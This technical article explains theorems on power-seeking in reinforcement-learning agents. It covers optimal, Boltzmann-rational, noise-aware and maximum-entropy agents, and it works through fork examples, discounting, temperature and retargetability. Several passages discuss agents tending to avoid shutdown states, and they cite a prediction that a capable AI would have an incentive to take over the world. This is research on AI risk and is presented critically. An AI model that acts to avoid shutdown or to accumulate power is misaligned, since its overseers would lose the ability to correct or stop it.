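# Power-seeking in Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents: the effects of temperature and discounting

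## What is proved about optimal agents and open options

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn numerical reward. Such an agent seeks power when it picks actions that leave it able to achieve many different goals later. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that intelligent agents with quite different goals would tend to seek power, because resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence.

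Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of that argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Roughly, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorems cover only optimal agents, which always take the best available action. Two common models drop that assumption. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses at random, with better options exponentially more likely, and its temperature sets how random the choice is. A maximum-entropy agent earns a bonus for varying its choices. How the tendency to keep options open changes in these agents depends on the temperature and on the discount factor, the weight they put on later reward. The optimal agent is the limiting case of zero temperature, so its theory comes first.

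### Decision processes and the fork

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of an agent acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. For a robot in a building, the states might be rooms, and the actions might be going through a particular door or staying put. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number for every time step it spends there. A policy is a rule for how to act in every state, such as "in the hall, take the left door; in the kitchen, stay put".

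The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward. If the agent earns 1 at every step forever, the value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 at γ = 1/2, and 1/(1 − γ) in general. The optimal value of a state, $V^*$, is the highest value that any policy achieves from it, and an optimal policy achieves the optimal value from every state.

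A final state, which Turner and colleagues call "terminal", is one that every action leads straight back to, such as the "game over" screen in Pac-Man. Mathematically, the agent stays there for ever and keeps collecting whatever reward the state carries.

A small environment, the fork, is enough to show most of what follows. From the start, going left leads to a final state A. Going right leads to a junction J, where the agent chooses between two final states, B and C. Going left earns, after the start, a total of γR(A)/(1 − γ). Going right earns γR(J) at the junction and then γ²/(1 − γ) times the better of R(B) and R(C). Multiplying both totals by (1 − γ)/γ leaves a simple comparison:

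- left is worth R(A);
- right is worth (1 − γ)R(J) + γ max(R(B), R(C)).

An agent with γ near 0 compares the reward at A with the reward at the junction and gives little weight to later rewards. When γ is near 1, the junction's own reward has almost no effect, and the agent compares A with the better of the two final states reachable from the junction.

### POWER: average optimal value, rescaled

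To say that right leads to more power, one needs a measure of power. Turner and colleagues start from a dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They let a reward function stand for a goal, and they average the optimal value of a state over a distribution of reward functions. Plain averaging has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their measure, POWER, subtracts the one and rescales the other:

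$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The expectation is over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At the final state A, $V^*$ is R(A)/(1 − γ), so $V^*$ − R(A) equals γR(A)/(1 − γ). The factor in front of the expectation cancels γ/(1 − γ), so POWER is the expected value of one uniform draw, 1/2. At the junction, the same algebra gives the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3. A state with direct access to three final states has POWER 3/4, and one with direct access to n of them has POWER n/(n + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before.

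For these states, γ makes no difference because the agent can reach its preferred state in one step. At the start of the fork, however, POWER = 2/3 + γ²/12, which rises from 2/3 for a short-sighted agent to 3/4 for a far-sighted one, which considers all three final states. Patience can also lower POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay or move to a neighbour that immediately sends it back. There, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises. If the neighbour has the better reward, the agent can collect it only every other step, and this restriction affects a patient agent more.

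One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. For a far-sighted agent, POWER changes mostly through irreversible moves. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie in a range of width w, their POWER differs by at most w(1 − γ), which approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Walking between two rooms through an open door therefore hardly changes a far-sighted agent's POWER, but locking the door behind it may.

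These results depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward function considered gives a reward of 1 at A and 0 elsewhere, A has the highest POWER of any state, even if it is a dead end. The figures 1/2 and 2/3 assume a uniform distribution, so someone who expects a different one can reject them. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that do not depend on any particular distribution.

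### What "most reward functions" means

The proofs use the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all versions made by shuffling which state gets which reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small orbit for Pac-Man. Going left means death by ghost, and going right lets the player end up with a cherry or an apple. Each version in the orbit assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in a different order. The agent chooses the outcome with the highest utility, so this is the same problem as the fork at γ = 1.

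| Left outcome | Right, one outcome | Right, other outcome | Optimal branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six versions, a vote share of 2/3. (Turner and colleagues describe each member of the orbit as voting for the branch it makes optimal.) Any three distinct utilities, not just 10, 5 and 0, give the same count, because the highest one lands on the left in a third of the permutations. With one shutdown state and 99 other final states, all within reach, shutdown would be optimal in 1% of the permutations.

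The formal definition of "most" is more lenient than the everyday one. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly reverse it. Members for which the two sides are equal are not counted, and an evenly split orbit still meets the definition. To rule out an even split in every orbit, the theorems also state that, under an extra condition, the opposite inequality does not hold for most reward functions, so in at least one orbit more members favor the larger set of options than the smaller one. The definition also applies to probability distributions over reward functions, which can be shuffled in the same way.

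The result does not depend on a prior over reward functions, since it applies to each orbit separately. But the count gives every permutation within an orbit equal weight, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice. Designers try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random. We also cannot tell from the count whether the few permutations without bad incentives are easy to find.

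### The tendency at each discount factor

At γ = 0, the agent may have no tendency to keep options open, because it considers only the next state's reward. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, two next states are equally likely to have the higher reward, however many options lie beyond each. In the fork, the agent is therefore as likely to prefer A as the junction.

At γ = 1 the picture is the reverse, and here Turner and colleagues have their most widely applicable result, theorem 6.13. It concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, for whom anything that happens on the way is irrelevant. What matters to such an agent is the long-run pattern of states it settles into: sitting in one state for ever, say, or alternating between two. Take two sets of long-run patterns that are reachable from the same state. The theorem has two conditions:

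1. Some swap of states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger one.
2. The remaining patterns that could be uniquely best for some reward function share no states with either set.

Then, for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern. If the larger set also has a pattern left over after the swap that is uniquely best for some reward function, the same statement with the two sets reversed is false.

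The fork meets these conditions. Swapping A with B turns "stay in A" into "stay in B", and "stay in C" is left over. The junction does not matter, nor would a corridor of fifty rooms between it and the final states. Proposition 6.12 gives the matching result for POWER at γ = 1. For most distributions, a state with more long-run patterns to choose from has at least as much POWER as one with fewer.

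A corollary of the theorem is that average-optimal agents tend not to settle in any given state if they could settle elsewhere. When shutdown is a final state, settling elsewhere requires never entering it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions over the game's states make it average-optimal to avoid the ghost, although hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score. The corollary does not restrict which states an agent passes through before it settles. A robot can leave the middle of a room, so it may well pass through there even if it would not choose to stay.

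Real agents discount, and when γ lies between the two extremes, the theory needs much stronger assumptions about the environment. Proposition 6.9 covers every γ from 0 to 1, but it requires the right branch to contain a copy of every course of action on the left, visiting the same states at the same times once some states are swapped. The plain fork doesn't meet this condition because the agent reaches its final state after one step on the left and two on the right, so no relabelling makes the visits line up. Adding a corridor state K on the left, between the start and A, fixes this because K can then be swapped with J, and A with B.

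The proof pairs reward functions. Suppose a reward function makes left strictly optimal in the repaired fork. Swapping the rewards of K and J, and those of A and B, exchanges the value of the left route, through K to A, with the lower value of the route through J to B. Right is then strictly optimal. Each reward function that favors left is paired in this way with a different one that favors right, so those favoring left cannot outnumber those favoring right in any orbit. Because the route to C has no counterpart on the left, right has an outright majority in some orbits at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Proposition 6.6 uses a similar copying condition to compare the POWER of two states.

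Even without the matching condition, right is optimal at least half the time on average over independent uniform rewards. Since R(A) is uniform, the probability that right is optimal equals the expected worth of right, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. This probability rises linearly with γ, from 1/2 for a myopic agent to 2/3 for a fully patient one.

Within a single orbit, however, left can be optimal more often than right. The rewards 20, 19, 17, 13 and 0 can be assigned to the fork's five states in 120 orders. By direct count, at γ = 1/2, left is optimal in 70 of these and right in 50. The split is 60 to 60 when γ is close to 0, and at γ = 1 right is optimal in 80 and left in 40. At γ = 1/2, going right yields an average of two rewards, the junction's and a final state's. When most numbers in a list are close to the highest and a few are far below, an average of two tends to be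 lower than a single typical number, and here the extra choice at the junction does not make up the difference. So "most reward functions favour open options" is false in the orbit sense for this fork at γ = 1/2, although it is true on average under the uniform distribution.

Turner and colleagues only partly answer how close γ must be to 1 for theorem 6.13 to be a reliable guide. They show that POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work how the probability of being optimal at γ = 1 relates to that probability at nearby values.

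### When the more powerful choice is optimal less often

An action that seeks POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions, although the two properties usually go together in the examples above. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. With uniform rewards and γ tending to 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with POWER 2/3. Yet the higher-POWER action is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, against 2/3 for the alternative.

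A simple layout gives exactly these figures. The agent chooses between a lodge and a crossroads. At the crossroads it must pick one of two final states. At the lodge it can stay forever or walk on to the crossroads. The lodge therefore offers three places to settle and the crossroads two, which gives POWER values of 3/4 and 2/3. But going to the lodge is optimal only if it is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the agent loses a step by going there first, so with any discounting it does better to head straight for the crossroads. The two measures differ because POWER is an average that includes how much value the third option adds when it is best, while the probability of being optimal reflects only how often the lodge is the better choice.

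Theorem 6.13 concerns where agents end up, so the example does not contradict it. The theorem extends to the first action only at a proper fork, where the two branches lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. In the example, everything reachable from the crossroads is also reachable from the lodge. Turner and colleagues think that proper forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement about environments that they do not prove.

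### From optimal agents to other agents

Researchers disagree about how much these results bear on actual AI systems, and Turner's own assessment has shifted. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog presentation of the same theory. He stands by its narrow technical claims but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in arguments for AI risk more generally.

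The original paper's theorems hold for optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, but learned policies are rarely optimal. The paper acknowledges this limitation, which is the one that matters most for softmax and maximum-entropy agents. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for suboptimal policies in an appendix, but they leave the study of such policies to future work and only expect their key conclusions to generalise. The proofs give some reason for caution. They count the reward functions for which each branch is optimal, regardless of how much better that branch is. An agent that chooses at random in proportion to exponentiated value also responds to the size of the difference, which the count leaves out.

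## Four agents that are all called softmax-rational

An agent that chooses "in proportion to exponentiated value" could be exponentiating any of several quantities, and researchers call more than one of the resulting agents Boltzmann-rational. These agents behave identically in a single decision but differ when one decision leads to another, because they treat their later choices differently.

Suppose that in the fork, A, on the left, gives a reward of 5, and B and C, on the right, give 10 and 0. The junction gives no reward, each final state gives its reward once and ends the episode, and there is no discounting. An optimal agent goes right and then picks B. At a temperature of 10, the four agents below go right with probabilities of 0.693, 0.622, 0.558 and 0.693.

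### Temperature and the softmax formula

Softmax turns a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

Here τ > 0 is the temperature. The odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their listed numbers, and they are multiplied by e, about 2.72, each time that difference grows by τ. The odds of choosing an option worth 10 over one worth 5 are 148 to 1 at τ = 1, 1.65 to 1 at τ = 10 and 1.05 to 1 at τ = 100.

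Multiplying all the rewards and the temperature by the same factor does not change the agent's behavior. A temperature is therefore high or low only relative to the differences in reward, and Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that one can always absorb it into the reward function. The notation can be confusing. Many papers use β = 1/τ, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call β a temperature although raising it makes the choice less random. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls β the inverse temperature, which is clearer.

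Softmax is also the way of choosing from the list that maximises expected value plus τ times entropy. The entropy of a choice, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out its probabilities are. It is 0 when one option is certain and log n when n options are equally likely, so a fair coin toss has entropy log 2, or about 0.693. Every softmax agent therefore trades value against randomness in its current choice, but the agents differ in the value they put on an action that leads to further choices.

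### Softmax over outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli model the decision in Pac-Man as a probability distribution over final outcomes. In the Boltzmann-rational version, each outcome o has probability proportional to exp(u(o)/τ), where u(o) is its utility. If an option is a lottery, the formula uses its expected utility.

In the fork, the three outcomes have these weights:

- A: exp(5/10) = 1.649
- B: exp(10/10) = 2.718
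- C: exp(0/10) = 1

The weights add up to 5.367, of which B and C contribute 3.718, so the chance of going right is 3.718/5.367 = 0.693.

This agent chooses its final state at the start, so it has no later choices to make assumptions about. If it chooses B or C, it passes through the junction without making another choice there.

### Softmax over optimal values

Most agents choose one action at a time, and the simplest way to add noise is to apply softmax to the optimal value of each action:

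$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(Q^*(s,a)/\tau\right)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent would receive by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Skalse and Abate call this policy Boltzmann-rational. They cite Ramachandran and Amir (2007) as an example of its use in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

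Going left has an optimal value of 5. Going right has an optimal value of 10, since an optimal agent at the junction would pick B. The chance of going right is therefore 2.718/(2.718 + 1.649) = 0.622. The worthless state C doesn't affect this calculation. But the agent is still noisy at the junction and picks C with probability 1/(2.718 + 1) = 0.269, so going right earns it 7.31 on average, rather than the 10 used in the calculation.

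Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object to this rule in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using an example shaped like the fork. Three routes between two places carry equal reward, but two of them share their first stretch. Softmax over optimal values gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The probabilities change for the return trip because the roads divide at different places. Their alternative gives each route a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, which makes all three equally likely in both directions. They call softmax's distortion label bias, a term from work on sequence models, and point out that it can make the best course of action less probable than a worse one. For example, if one of the two routes that share a road became slightly better than the rest, the separate route would still be the most likely.

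They also compared the two rules on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The most likely route under the route-based rule matched at least 90% of the distance actually driven on 53.0% of the 7,403 test trips, against 50.4% for softmax over optimal values. The difference is statistically significant but small. Each trip had a fixed destination, so the comparison is evidence about how people choose between routes, not about whether they keep destinations open.

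### Noise-aware softmax

An agent that knows it will be noisy later can take this into account:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(Q^{\pi}(s,a)/\tau\right)$$

The value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the agent's average return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the same noisy policy $\pi$. The policy appears on both sides of the formula, but in a finite tree we can compute it by working backwards from the final choices.

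At the junction, the agent picks B with probability 2.718/3.718 = 0.731, so the junction is worth 0.731 × 10 = 7.31. At the start, the agent compares 7.31 with 5, using weights exp(0.731) = 2.077 and exp(0.5) = 1.649, so it goes right with probability 2.077/3.726 = 0.558. Here the bad option at the junction lowers the value of going right, because the agent might choose it by mistake.

The formula comes from research on how people infer one another's intentions. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) use it to model the behaviour an observer expects from someone pursuing a goal, and note that it is sometimes called a Boltzmann policy. Turner and Tadepalli cite this paper for Boltzmann rationality, but their rule, softmax over outcomes, is different and gives 0.693 here rather than 0.558.

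In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated aliens move towards one of three goals and rated which goal was likeliest. A model in which the alien could change its goal had a correlation of up to 0.98 with the ratings, while a model with a single fixed goal reached 0.83. Every model used the same noise-aware rule, so the results are evidence about how people think of goals. They do not show that noise-aware softmax describes behaviour better than softmax over optimal values.

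Reinforcement learning has a similar contrast in the cliff-walking task, a textbook exercise in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) recall in *Viability of Future Actions* that the SARSA algorithm learns to behave more safely there than Q-learning does. SARSA estimates the value of the noisy policy it follows, while Q-learning estimates the value of continuing optimally. The match with the two softmax rules is loose, because the noise in the textbook version is an occasional random action that ignores value.

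### The entropy-regularised agent

The fourth agent treats randomness as part of its objective. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t) + \tau\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where H is the entropy of its action choice at that step. For the version known as maximum causal entropy, Skalse and Abate point to Ziebart's work from 2010, and they take the formula for the best policy from a 2017 paper by Haarnoja and colleagues:

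$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\tau\right)$$

This is softmax again, but $Q_{\text{soft}}$ includes the entropy bonuses the agent will collect after the action as well as the rewards. When τ = 0, the objective is ordinary reward maximisation, and for any positive τ the best policy is partly random, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes.

At the junction, the entropy-regularised agent picks B with probability 0.731, just as the noise-aware agent does, and expects a utility of 7.31. It also receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its choice. The entropy of a 0.731 to 0.269 choice is 0.582, so at τ = 10 the bonus is 5.82 and the value of the junction is 13.13. At the start, the weights are exp(1.313) = 3.718 for right and 1.649 for left, so the agent goes right with probability 3.718/5.367 = 0.693. This agent values the junction more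 than the best final state it leads to, because it receives the bonus for having a choice there.

That makes the entropy-regularised agent different from an agent that merely makes mistakes. Skalse and Abate suggest that the objective may be a plausible model of human behaviour, because people with limited abilities presumably avoid plans that are very sensitive to mistakes. They give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train even though a route with connections would be slightly faster if nothing went wrong.

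In the fork version of this choice, the direct train is worth 8, and the other route is worth 10 if the traveller makes the connection and 0 otherwise. At τ = 10, the noise-aware agent values the connecting route at 7.31 and takes the direct train 52% of the time. The entropy-regularised agent values the connecting route at 13.13 and takes it 63% of the time. It would behave as in the example only if the direct train offered harmless choices. With two actions on board that make no difference to the journey, such as sitting by the window or by the aisle, the agent would receive an extra 10 log 2 = 6.93, which would raise the value of the direct train to 14.93. Whether an entropy bonus makes an agent cautious therefore depends on where in the environment it can vary its actions without harm.

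### How the chance of going right changes with temperature

The chance of going right in the original fork, with utilities of 5 on the left and 10 and 0 on the right, varies with temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Softmax over outcomes | Softmax over optimal values | Noise-aware softmax | Entropy-regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
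| 10 | 0.693 | 0.622 | 0.558 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.501 | 0.667 |
| very high | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

As the temperature approaches 0, all four agents behave like the optimal agent. The noise at the junction and the entropy bonus both disappear, so each agent just compares 10 with 5. Even at τ = 1, the differences between the agents are too small to show in the table.

At very high temperatures, the utilities stop mattering and the choice probabilities depend only on the number of options. Softmax over outcomes chooses between three final states, two of which are on the right, so it goes right with probability 2/3. Softmax over optimal values and noise-aware softmax choose between two actions, left and right, so they choose each with probability 1/2.

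The entropy-regularised agent also chooses between two actions, but it looks ahead to the entropy at the junction. Going right half the time would give it an entropy of 0.693 at the start and, in half of all cases, another 0.693 at the junction, for an average total of 1.040. Going right two thirds of the time lowers the entropy at the start to 0.637 but raises the expected entropy at the junction to 0.462. The total is then 1.099, or log 3, which is the maximum entropy for three outcomes.

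The agents differ further when the right branch gains a useless option, another final state worth 0. At τ = 10, the chance of going right rises from 0.693 to 0.741 under softmax over outcomes and for the entropy-regularised agent. It stays at 0.622 under softmax over optimal values, since the best option on the right is unchanged. It falls from 0.558 to 0.519 under noise-aware softmax, because the agent now has one more way to go wrong. Theorems about softmax agents therefore need to specify the rule, since the same extra option can raise, lower or not affect the chance of going right.

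### Why an entropy bonus reproduces softmax over outcomes

Softmax over outcomes and the entropy-regularised agent give the same probabilities at every temperature, although the first picks an outcome at the start and the second decides step by step. This follows from a standard property of entropy, that the entropy of the final outcome equals the expected total entropy of the choices along the way. In a deterministic tree, exactly one path leads to each outcome, so the outcome's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices on that path, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the fork at τ = 10, the first choice has an entropy of 0.617. The agent reaches the junction 69.3% of the time, and the choice there has an entropy of 0.582. The expected total is 0.617 + 0.693 × 0.582 = 1.020, which is also the entropy of the distribution over A, B and C.

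Without discounting, then, the entropy-regularised agent maximises expected utility plus τ times the entropy of the outcome. It can produce any distribution over outcomes by adjusting its choices at each step, and the softmax distribution maximises this sum. More generally, in a deterministic environment without discounting, the agent follows each path, or trajectory, with probability proportional to exp(return/τ), where the return is the total reward along the path. Ziebart and colleagues applied this rule to the taxi routes with τ = 1.

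Levine reaches the same formula by treating control as statistical inference. He gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal, with the probability of "yes" proportional to exp(reward). Given that every step was optimal, the probability of a path is proportional to its probability under the environment's dynamics multiplied by exp(return), or by exp(return/τ) with a temperature τ. In a deterministic environment, the dynamics factor is the same for every possible path and drops out.

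The two agents agree only if the entropy bonus comes from choices between distinct outcomes. The two seats on the direct train broke this condition, since the agent earned a bonus for a choice that didn't affect where it ended up.

The path formula can favour risky options when the environment is random. Suppose going left still yields 5, but going right now leads to a coin toss by the environment, which yields 10 or 0. Both options have an expected utility of 5. At τ = 1, weighting each path by its probability times its exponentiated return gives right a weight of (exp(10) + exp(0))/2, about 11,014, and left a weight of exp(5), about 148. The agent would go right 98.7% of the time, as if it could choose how the coin lands. Levine describes this fault as risk-seeking behaviour that comes from assuming too much control over the environment.

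He corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed and optimising only the agent's own choices, which leads back to the objective of expected reward plus the entropy of those choices. In the coin-toss example, the agent then goes right half the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the word "causal" in a similar way. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of the agent's actions, given what it knows at each step, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. If the agent earned a bonus for the entropy of whole paths, it would have a reason to seek out coin tosses.

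Discounting also breaks the equality, because the entropy at the junction then counts for less than the entropy at the start. Levine models discounting as a 1 − γ chance, at each step, of moving to a state with no further reward. This makes even a deterministic environment random, so the simple path formula no longer applies. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) uses the formula and sets γ to 1 for convenience.

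### Which fields use which rule

According to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), most Bayesian models of how people infer one another's goals account for mistakes only by adding Boltzmann noise to individual actions, which misses higher-level mistakes such as a bad plan. The noise-aware rule in Baker and colleagues' paper is an example of this approach. Skalse and Abate report that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms make one of three assumptions about the observed agent: that it is optimal, that it follows softmax over optimal values, or that it maximises reward plus causal entropy.

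Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions, mainly uses the entropy-regularised objective. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes maximum entropy as a mainstream framework for off-policy methods, which can learn from data gathered by earlier versions of the agent. The best-known example is soft actor-critic. Modern versions adjust the temperature throughout training to keep the entropy of the agent's actions near a preset target, so a calculation at a single temperature, like the ones above, describes such an agent only at one point in its training.

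## Which softmax agents keep the tendency of optimal agents

The counting proofs for optimal agents pair each reward function that favours the smaller branch with another that favours the larger one. Turner and Tadepalli show that this pairing depends on very little of what makes an agent optimal, mainly that its choice shifts when two outcomes swap utilities. They call a decision rule with this property retargetable, and they prove that softmax over outcomes is retargetable at every temperature. Their theorem does not directly cover agents that apply softmax one action at a time, but in the undiscounted fork, a lemma from the same paper extends the result to softmax over optimal values and to the entropy-regularised agent. Noise-aware softmax does not meet the lemma's conditions, and above a certain temperature it can favour the branch with fewer options.

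### The swap argument

In his thesis, Turner presents the argument with playing cards. Box A holds a diamond, and Box B holds a heart and a spade. The agent draws one card, and a utility function gives each card a number. This is the fork again, with the diamond as the left final state and the other two cards as the right final states.

Suppose the agent uses softmax over outcomes and, under some utility function u, is more likely to draw from box A than from box B.

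1. Swap the utilities of the diamond and the heart. The softmax formula uses only a card's own utility and the list of all the utilities on offer, and that list has not changed. The heart therefore has exactly the chance that the diamond had before.
2. The diamond's chance was above 1/2, because the agent favoured box A and box A holds nothing else. So the heart's chance is now above 1/2.
3. The heart is in box B, so the agent now favours box B.
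4. Go back to u and swap the diamond with the spade instead. The same steps show that the agent again favours box B.

Every utility function that favours box A therefore leads to two that favour box B. None of these is counted twice, because a function reached from u by the heart swap and from another function v by the spade swap would give the heart and the spade each a chance above 1/2, which is impossible. So in every orbit, at least twice as many utility functions favour box B as favour box A.

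Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule to show that the check for repeats matters. With utilities listed in the order diamond, heart, spade, the rule favours box A at (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and box B at the other three permutations. From each permutation that favours A, both swaps lead to one that favours B. But these six swaps produce only three distinct permutations, each of them twice, so the rule favours each box at three permutations.

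The general definition replaces the two swaps with n permutations. A rule is n-retargetable from A to B if each permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B, and no two permutations ever produce the same result. By Theorem 3.6, at least n times as many settings in every orbit then favour B as favour A. The "most reward functions" of the original theorems is the case n = 1, which allows an even split.

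In a dialogue by Turner, a character called Bob objects that the agent could ignore the utilities and always take the diamond. The theorem does not apply to that agent, because it is not retargetable. An agent that draws a card uniformly at random also ignores the utilities, but it is trivially retargetable because it favours box B under every utility function, so there is never a preference for A to redirect.

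### What the theorem asks of the environment

Proposition A.11 in Turner and Tadepalli's paper applies this argument to seven decision rules, including softmax over outcomes. If the set B contains n copies of the set A, then at every temperature, each orbit has at least n times as many utility functions that make B the more likely choice as ones that make A the more likely choice. Theorem A.13 extends the result to any rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options.

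When each option leads to one certain outcome, n is the number of options in B divided by the number in A, rounded down. So n is 2 for two cards against one, 2 for five against two, and 99 for 99 final states against shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that having 500 times as many options makes a branch better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove a version of this for optimal agents too.

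For options with uncertain results, comparing the number of options is not enough. A copy of a gamble must have the same probabilities over relabelled outcomes. Each swap of outcomes must also leave the full menu of options unchanged and must not disturb the copies made by the other swaps. For example, suppose left leads to outcome a for certain, and right offers a choice between two coin tosses, one between b and c and the other between d and e. Right has two options to left's one, but neither is a copy of a certain outcome. If the utilities 20, 19, 17, 13 and 0 are assigned to the five outcomes in all 120 orders, a direct count shows that left has the highest expected utility in 64 of them and right in 56. A softmax agent at a temperature close to 0 favors the same branch in each order, so it favors the branch with more options in fewer than half of them.

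It is an open question how often real decisions have this copying structure. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalises instrumental convergence differently and reaches the related conclusion that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so convergence does not help predict the choice. Discounting can also break the copying structure, as it did in the plain fork, where the left route reaches its final state a step sooner.

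For the card game itself the condition holds with n = 2. At a temperature of 1, Turner and Tadepalli give these probabilities for the six versions of the utilities 10, 5 and 0:

| Diamond (box A) | Heart (box B) | Spade (box B) | Chance of box A | Chance of box B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
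| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Box B is more likely in four versions and box A in two. This is the optimal agent's vote, with the certainties slightly softened.

The guaranteed ratio does not depend on temperature. The proof uses the softmax formula only to show that a card's chance is a function of the utilities, which is true at both τ = 0.01 and τ = 1,000. The number n comes entirely from the environment, so the result is robust, but we cannot tell from n how strongly a particular agent leans towards the larger set.

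### Rules that are not softmax

The other rules in proposition A.11 show that the argument requires little rationality. One picks the outcome with the lowest utility. It also favours box B two to one, since the worst of the three cards is in box B two times out of three. Another, the satisficer, picks at random among all options above a threshold. At a threshold of 3, it always draws from box B when the diamond is worth 0, and otherwise it is equally likely to draw from either box. Box B is therefore more likely in a third of the versions and tied with box A in the rest. The two-to-one guarantee still holds, because ties do not count and box A is never more likely. The list also includes a quantiliser, which chooses at random from the top fraction of options, and an agent that draws k options at random and keeps the best.

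Turner and Tadepalli apply the same definition to learning algorithms, where the noise comes during training. In one example, a learner has five possible actions, each with a fixed reward. It explores at random for a fraction ε of 100 trials, then settles on the action that looks best. It finds the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, which is 92% for ε = 0.1. Despite this random exploration, the learner keeps the optimal agent's four-to-one tendency to choose one of four given actions over the fifth.

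Their longest example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player starts in a room full of traps. If the reward depends on what is on screen at step 1,000, most rewards make leaving the first room optimal, because far more screens are possible once the player has left. But a learning algorithm has the same tendency only if it explores well enough to find the way out. They argue that DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, doesn't leave the first room for any reward that counts the items the player carries, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. With an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, swapping the reward for a key with the reward for a sword is enough to make the trained agent leave.

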